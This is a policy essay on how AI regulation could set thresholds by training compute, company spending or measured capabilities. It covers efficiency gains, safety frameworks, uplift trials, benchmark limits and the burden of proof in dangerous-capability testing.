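Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by combining training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 developer needed about 44 times less compute than a 2019 developer for the same result, so efficiency nearly doubled every year.

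At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ FLOP a little over three and a half years from now. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and efficiency may improve at a different rate in much larger models.

Some companies have reduced the compute needed for training much faster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost around $500,000. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times as large, and the resulting model beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. That run used roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

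One proposed fix is "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP used in a training run by how much more efficient the company's methods are than a reference method. But the result depends heavily on the test used to measure efficiency. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic was 48 times more efficient at predicting computer code and 127 times more efficient at predicting solutions to math problems. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore count as 4.8 × 10²⁵ using the code figure, which is below the American threshold, or 1.27 × 10²⁶ using the math figure, which is above it.

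Distillation saves compute in a different way, by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of training text. This takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text and nine trillion other tokens takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold even with the synthetic data counted. This total excludes the much larger amount of compute used to train the large model, although the small model benefits from it.

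### What OpenAI's loss data add

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its models' loss at the end of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyzes the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

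This doesn't establish a sevenfold increase in efficiency, because a company can lower loss with better methods or more compute, and the trend alone doesn't separate the two. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a lot of unused computing capacity within months. That seems plausible, and it would make the jump partly a one-time catch-up.

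*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its data for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If newer models use longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later speedup. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artifact. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small.

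Whatever its cause, the acceleration is a problem for a fixed compute threshold. Caputo warned in early 2025 that progress through larger pretraining runs might be ending, which would have undermined regulations that relied on that trend. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again. Rules rewritten around either trend would have been out of date within about a year.

### The same base model with different abilities

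Even predicting a model's loss accurately would not be enough to predict its capabilities. Faisal reports figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
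| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below o3.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using loss in shared safety standards. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms and data. But as Kaplan (2026) points out in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

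Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But a FLOP used for reinforcement learning can add much more capability than one used for pretraining, and the law counts them equally. Other kinds of further training can use even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For the model in the worked example, that is at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far too little to bring its total above 10²⁶.

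A model can also perform better after training if its user lets it reason for longer, or has it make several attempts and keeps the best one. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could give a model below a compute threshold the capabilities of models above it. A model as weak as GPT-4, though, might not make good use of 100,000 times more computation. But counting run-time compute toward the threshold would make a model's legal status depend on how somebody uses it, which the developer can't know before release. One customer might use a thousand times as much compute on a question as another.

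The evidence since then mostly supports Ord. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers scaled up reinforcement learning and run-time compute. One of its four measures, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may miss much of what newer models do well. Models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR researchers have suggested this as a reason why the loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend while two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

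Run-time compute costs money. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. A casual user may be unable to afford the best results, but a well-funded attacker who needs to succeed only once probably can.

### Whether compute can still serve as a filter

The main arguments about compute thresholds date from 2024, before reasoning models such as o1 were available. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

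In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, with capability evaluations as a supplement. Such a filter can be useful even if it is wrong about many individual models. If it selects a harmless model, the developer has to run some tests, which should show that nothing more is necessary.

Hooker was right about how quickly the relationship would change. Heim and Koessler's argument still holds in principle, but a filter must not miss dangerous models, because nobody examines the models it lets through. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would now miss any dangerous model among the many Claude models below it. The EU's threshold is safer because it probably still covers most of those models, although Anthropic said that many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ without giving figures.

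The EU also uses compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended, since exceeding the threshold leads to evaluations and the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The American state laws are further from their recommendation because crossing 10²⁶ FLOP leads mainly to reports, and no public authority tests the model.

Sacks objects that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers and give an advantage to the best-funded labs. How much it would burden them depends on what the threshold triggers. At Magic's costs, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take tens of millions of dollars, and a company that can afford this can probably also afford a set of standard tests. Yearly audits and a full-time compliance team would be much harder for a company with 30 employees to justify.

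Updating a fixed compute threshold is difficult because there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. It covers more and more ordinary models, which favors raising it, but better methods also let developers build dangerous models below it, which favors lowering it, and no single number fixes both problems. The Commission can amend its threshold, whereas California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The center wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on capabilities instead.

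A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. As backslashN points out, proposals for international agreements often rely on monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier training is supposed to need. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes a tenth as many chips as reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, and a smaller cluster is much easier to overlook.

### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Their threshold of $1 billion in yearly AI research spending would clearly cover Anthropic, and nobody would need to know how much compute went into each version of Claude.

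Spending should also stay useful as a measure for longer than compute as methods improve. A company that learns to train the same model for a tenth of the cost will probably spend the savings on more experiments or a better model, so its research budget stays large even if every run falls below the compute threshold. The budget includes work on reinforcement learning and tools, which a measure of pretraining compute would leave out. Like a company license, the rule can also cover security and unreleased models.

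A spending threshold exempts small companies more directly than a compute threshold does, which should appeal to people who share Sacks's concern. It is also fairly easy to check from a company's accounts, though companies could argue about what counts as AI research. Revenue is simpler to verify but is a weaker indicator of capability, because a well-funded lab that has not launched a product can have the best model and almost no revenue.

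Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold could miss a small company with very efficient methods. Magic's training run cost $4 million, so the company would have to do 250 such runs in a year to reach the threshold from training alone. This shows that more efficient methods can make spending a poor guide to capability, as they did with compute. It doesn't show that a small company can already reach the frontier, because Magic's model beat open base models but not the best closed ones.

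Like other rules aimed at companies, a spending rule doesn't cover someone who cheaply retrains an open-weight model to help with cyberattacks. Foreign developers are another problem because a regulator may not be able to see their accounts. Counting planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, helps cover a fast-growing company, but only if the company reports its plans honestly.

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act combine compute with company size, but a company of any size has no duties under these rules until it has at least started to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that spent $5 billion on AI but kept every model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be exempt. Lawmakers could close this gap by covering companies that meet either condition. They would then need lighter duties for small companies that qualify on compute alone, and they would still miss a capable model that a small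 lab trained with little money and compute, which only a test of the model could identify.

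## How a measured capability can be written into a rule

A rule based on measured capability needs more detail than one based on compute or company size, because a court can't apply a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" unless the law specifies how to measure them. A usable rule has seven parts, shown in the table for an invented law on hacking.

| Part | What the law has to settle | Invented example |
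|---|---|---|
| Harm | What it wants to prevent | An attack that shuts down hospitals or a power network |
| Ability | What a model could do to make that harm likelier | Breaking into a well-defended network without human help |
| Test | How to measure the ability | 100 hacking tasks that a government institute keeps secret |
| Score | Which result triggers the rule | Solving 50% of the tasks |
| Elicitation | How hard testers must try | Two weeks of work by specialists, with hacking tools and without the model's safeguards |
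| Safety margin | How far the line is below the danger | Experts expect real danger at 65%, so the line is 15 points lower |
| Consequence | What the developer must then do | Get a license before public release |

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, for example with tools, better instructions or further training. If the law doesn't specify how much elicitation is required, a developer can spend one afternoon on it and truthfully report a low test score.

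Existing rules leave some of these parts to companies or keep them secret. Companies write their own tiers under the EU's Code of Practice, and the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified.

### From an acceptable risk to a level of ability

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets how likely and severe a harm is allowed to be. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

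*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they address the harm directly and let a regulator treat cyber and biological dangers consistently. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company has a reason to underestimate the risk when its release depends on the estimate. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

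For example, a regulator might decide that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose ten groups attempt one each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The model would reach the limit if it doubled each group's chance, so the capability threshold would be a doubling. If a hundred groups tried, the threshold would be an increase of only 10%.

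These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well. But the calculation shows that the right threshold depends partly on the number of attackers and the strength of society's defenses, so it can change even if the models don't. According to the paper, companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

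### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background.

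The second threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. The policy suggests comparing this with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, which keeps the baseline fixed, unlike the rising baseline in the Romney group's 2024 bill.

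The first threshold triggers protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3. They include automated filters that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and better security for the model's weights. At the second threshold, Anthropic would cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong, and would share the most worrying attack routes with policymakers.

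The policy therefore specifies the harm, the ability and the consequence, but not the test, score, amount of elicitation or safety margin. It also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for cyber capabilities and, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), requires organizations to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy used tests chosen in advance, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, and included a sixfold safety buffer intended to trigger a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these requirements with a more general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed methods quickly become outdated and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

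Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully followed the old rules. Some tests did not use basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. The company thought the resulting risk was minimal, but lawmakers should be careful about putting a precise buffer into a statute if a leading developer could not reliably measure one.

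The February 2026 rewrite loosened a more important commitment, Anthropic's promise to have adequate safeguards regardless of what other developers did. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay development or deployment in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

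GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about these constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. That seems fair to Anthropic, but it is also a good argument for legislation, because a law could apply the same threshold to its competitors. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

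A developer can also weaken its filters while the threshold stays the same. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. A law that specified only the threshold would leave such decisions entirely to the developer.

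### Decisions without a fixed score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model has reached the first biological threshold but not the second. The next model, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better in an exercise for expert teams. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's judgment was often poor.

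Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic's policy contains no such number. Experts can reasonably weigh many kinds of evidence together, but a developer refused a license on the basis of such a judgment would have little idea what to improve.

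Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even harder to tie to a particular model, because a company can reach it by expecting AI to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had reached the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a law would have to specify whether the duties apply to the company immediately or only to the first model that has the capability.

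Outside reviewers do not always accept a company's reasoning. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and concluded that it did not adequately support the company's argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

### OpenAI's and Google's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of capability. "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while "Critical" capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Under the framework's 2025 text, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

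On August 7, 2026, OpenAI applied the cyber threshold to an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that recent test results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore acted without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

The framework also has gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. That version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a High rating does not guarantee a fixed level of protection.

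Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The new version adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes both this addition and a stricter security standard as improvements, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited accountability to outsiders.

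METR compared 12 companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight included conditions for halting development, and only seven covered how to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. A regulator that adopted the companies' thresholds without adding its own testing rules could therefore get results that are not comparable.

### Trials that measure help to novices

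A biological threshold usually concerns uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. The most direct evidence comes from trials with a comparison group.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in a real laboratory and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

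Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference could have been due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making no difference, but also with it doubling the success rate.

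So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect on the complete process. A similar trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Eight weeks of laboratory work for 640 people would be expensive to repeat for every new model.

Computer-based tests are easier to run than laboratory trials, but they can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert results. This study would clearly trigger a rule that applies when AI doubles novices' performance, but the laboratory trial would not.

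The laboratory trial tests something closer to the feared harm, because someone who can answer questions about making a virus may still be unable to make one. But it tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show that the models of late 2026 are safe. Zhang's study also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the participants weren't getting as much out of the models as a determined attacker with more practice might.

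### A trial with a line set in advance

Amazon has come closest to publishing a complete capability threshold. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The participants planned simulated attacks, most of them meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used only ordinary internet search, another used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second.

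Each plan's scores came from four to six ratings by experts who did not know which plans involved AI. The researchers had defined material uplift beforehand as an improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale that was statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 100, an increase from 30 to 38 would be too small, however many participants there were. The improvement also had to appear both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise a plan.

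Only the radiological plans met the criteria. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its content filters, and a repeat test no longer showed material uplift. This is a good model for a rule because the result had a clear consequence and the developer could fix the problem and retest. But Amazon set the threshold itself, and nobody could carry out the plans to check whether the experts had judged them correctly.

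The comparison group matters as much as the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing how much the new Beam model and Kimi K3, an existing model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Like the test in the Romney group's bill, this design measures only what one more release adds, so it can't by itself show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift, while acknowledging that the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant. That conclusion would need evidence of how good the plans were in absolute terms.

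### Cyber tests and task length

Cyber capabilities are easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported results for OpenAI's o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. That four-challenge difference would be a weak reason to license one model and not the other.

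The UK AI Security Institute sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2025, it reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model that could complete tasks usually requiring more than ten years of experience. These levels are more informative for a law than a single average, since a model could score highly by solving only easy tasks.

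METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same ones, and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The original study, in March 2025, used about 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research, and found that this length had been doubling for leading models roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take people about an hour half the time, but at an 80% success rate it could manage only tasks of about 15 minutes. A law that covered "models able to do an hour's work" would therefore have to specify a success rate.

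Task length also indicates little about danger unless the tasks involve a dangerous ability, and METR now uses other evidence too. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's performance on one AI research task and information that Anthropic supplied. METR thought the model was unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research, but was uncertain.

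### Who bears the doubt

Suppose a model solves 46 of the 100 tasks in the invented hacking law, which requires a license at 50%. The score is below the line, but a different set of 100 tasks might have given a different result. If the tasks are a random sample of the relevant kind, the standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 36% to 56%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the 50% threshold. A law that specifies only "50%" doesn't settle how to treat a model in this position.

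| Rule | Result for 46 of 100 | Scores that avoid the license requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must prove the ability is below 50% | License required | 40 or less |
| The score alone decides | No license required | 49 or less |
| The state must prove the ability is above 50% | No license required | 59 or less |

The same model with the same score needs a license under the first rule but not under the other two. For any score from 41 to 59, the result depends on who has to prove what. OpenAI treated Astra much as the first rule would, acting because it could not rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic took the opposite approach to its second biological threshold and concluded, despite some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it.

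A longer test would reduce the doubt. If the model still solved 46% of the tasks, about 600 tasks would bring the top of the interval below 50%. This assumes the tasks are independent, so 600 slight variations on the same few problems would not help much. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to run the extra tasks. If the state has to prove danger, the developer benefits from a short and imprecise test, so the law would need to set a minimum length.

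The law must also count every test a developer runs. A model whose true success rate is 50% has about a 3% chance of scoring 40 or less on one test. If its developer can take five tests with fresh tasks and submit only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 13%.

Lawmakers could also rely on the safety margin when a model scores 46%. Even the top of the interval, 56%, is below the 65% at which experts in the example expect real danger, so lawmakers could reasonably decide that the margin already covers the sampling error and base the decision on the score alone. But if they also want the margin to cover better tools that people might build after the test, the remaining 9 points may not be enough.

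The burden of proof could also depend on the consequence. A doubtful test result could be enough to require a developer to keep its filters on until it has run more tests, because that requirement is relatively mild. A ban on release or a prison sentence is much more serious, which is a good reason to make the state prove that the model exceeds the threshold.

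## Where capability tests fail as a legal trigger

A law can fully define a capability threshold and still misclassify a model. The law may delay a harmless product if the test score overstates what the model can do, or let a dangerous model go on sale with official approval if the score understates it.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test score is useful to a regulator only if it predicts what the model can do outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared them on tasks from the group's own work, using the standard it expects of employees. Neither model met that standard, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

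A law based on the index would treat these two models alike, but one with a 75% threshold on Epoch's tasks would cover only Fable 5.2. Other tasks could give the opposite result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round of Epoch's study, which suggests why benchmarks and real work differ. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In one of Epoch's more open-ended tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about those models' abilities.

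Mistakes like this would ruin many cyberattacks, so a benchmark could overstate the danger. But an experienced hacker might notice and fix the mistake, while a novice might not. A legal test should therefore specify both the task and who is using the model.

Weak benchmarks are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Almost half of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. The review covered research published between 2018 and 2024, so these percentages may not apply to the dangerous-capability tests that companies and governments run now.

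Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the ability being tested, choosing tasks that represent it, and keeping unrelated skills from affecting the score. For example, a hacking test should include many kinds of networks, and a model shouldn't fail because it put a correct answer in the wrong format.

It also makes sense to test each dangerous ability separately, because an overall score can hide differences between them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

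### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A low score shows only that the model failed with the tools and effort the testers used. The score depends heavily on the harness (or "scaffold"), the software that gives a model its task, stores its notes and runs its tools.

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

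These games don't test dangerous capabilities, and remembering earlier moves probably helps more in a long game than in many other tasks. But the problem also occurs outside games. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, better elicitation made a much larger difference than a newer version of the model.

Improved scaffolding also makes it hard to tell how fast the models themselves are improving. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a benchmark of real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out, but the newer models also had stronger scaffolding.

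A model can therefore cross a legal threshold after approval without any change to its weights. Strands Agents says its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tripling from 20% to 60% would take a model past the 50% score at which the invented hacking law requires a license.

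A safety margin could cover such a jump, but it would have to be very wide. If danger begins at 65%, the legal threshold would have to be about 22%, and the law would cover many models that never become dangerous. Regular retesting seems better for models that stay on the developer's servers. A license could expire after a year, or the regulator could reopen it when a new harness greatly improves the scores of similar models. Neither would help once the weights are published, so open-weight models need a wider margin from the start.

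The regulator should also try several scaffolds and use the best result. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested five models with three scaffolds, warns that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. A standard scaffold is fair for ranking models, but a safety test needs to find the most a capable attacker could achieve. Even the best result is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated attempts, and still describes its results as a "conservative lower bound".

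### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top and it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. They measured it with an index from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the two models score 95% and 93%. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, here 20, in place of the number itself. This gives a standard error of about 7.5 points, so R is about 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which counts as very high saturation.

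If the calculation used all 400 questions, the index would be only 0.24. The same change across the whole sample left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category, although the benchmarks' ranking changed little. The figure of 29 is therefore quite sensitive to the method, but some benchmarks are clearly much more saturated than others.

A saturated test can still work as a legal trigger. If a law requires a license at 50% and every new model scores 100%, every new model needs a license, which may be what lawmakers wanted. Saturation is a problem when the law has a second, higher threshold, or when a regulator wants to know how much danger a new model adds beyond existing ones, because two models with perfect scores could have very different abilities.

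OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra reached the limit of what ExploitBench, a hacking test, can measure. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 100% on it, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. A regulator could use ExploitGym for now, but Astra's successors may soon reach the limit of that test too.

Writing harder tests takes time and money, so researchers have also tried to get more information from old ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had AI judges compare how models solved easy tasks, using pairs of transcripts with correct solutions, and used these comparisons to predict performance on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline using only the saturated scores.

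That baseline was easy to beat because it assumed each new model was as good as the average model of the previous half-year. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, and a regulator most needs a warning when a new kind of model appears. It could still be a useful extra check, but a law would have to give the regulator access to full transcripts, because hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science.

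### Training a dangerous skill out of a model

In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

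If the legal threshold had been 85% on this test, the cut would have let Moonshot release the model without a license. That would be a good outcome if the model had become less dangerous, since a threshold should encourage developers to make safer models. But if Moonshot had only removed material that resembled the test, the model might fail the test's tasks and still be able to carry out other attacks.

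To tell the difference, outsiders could give both versions hacking tasks that Moonshot had never seen. If the released version also scored about ten points lower on those, the loss of skill would probably be real. Moonshot designed the cut and ran the test itself, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures before it published the weights. Outsiders have been able to test the released version since the weights came out on November 4, but they would still need Moonshot's other version to measure the effect of the cut.

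A real loss of skill can also be temporary. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on hacking material again, and K3.1 Pro is already good at programming. Moonshot reports that it scores 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator should therefore measure an open-weight model's hacking ability after a fixed amount of retraining, such as $100,000 worth. If the score returns to 90%, the regulator should use that score to classify the model.

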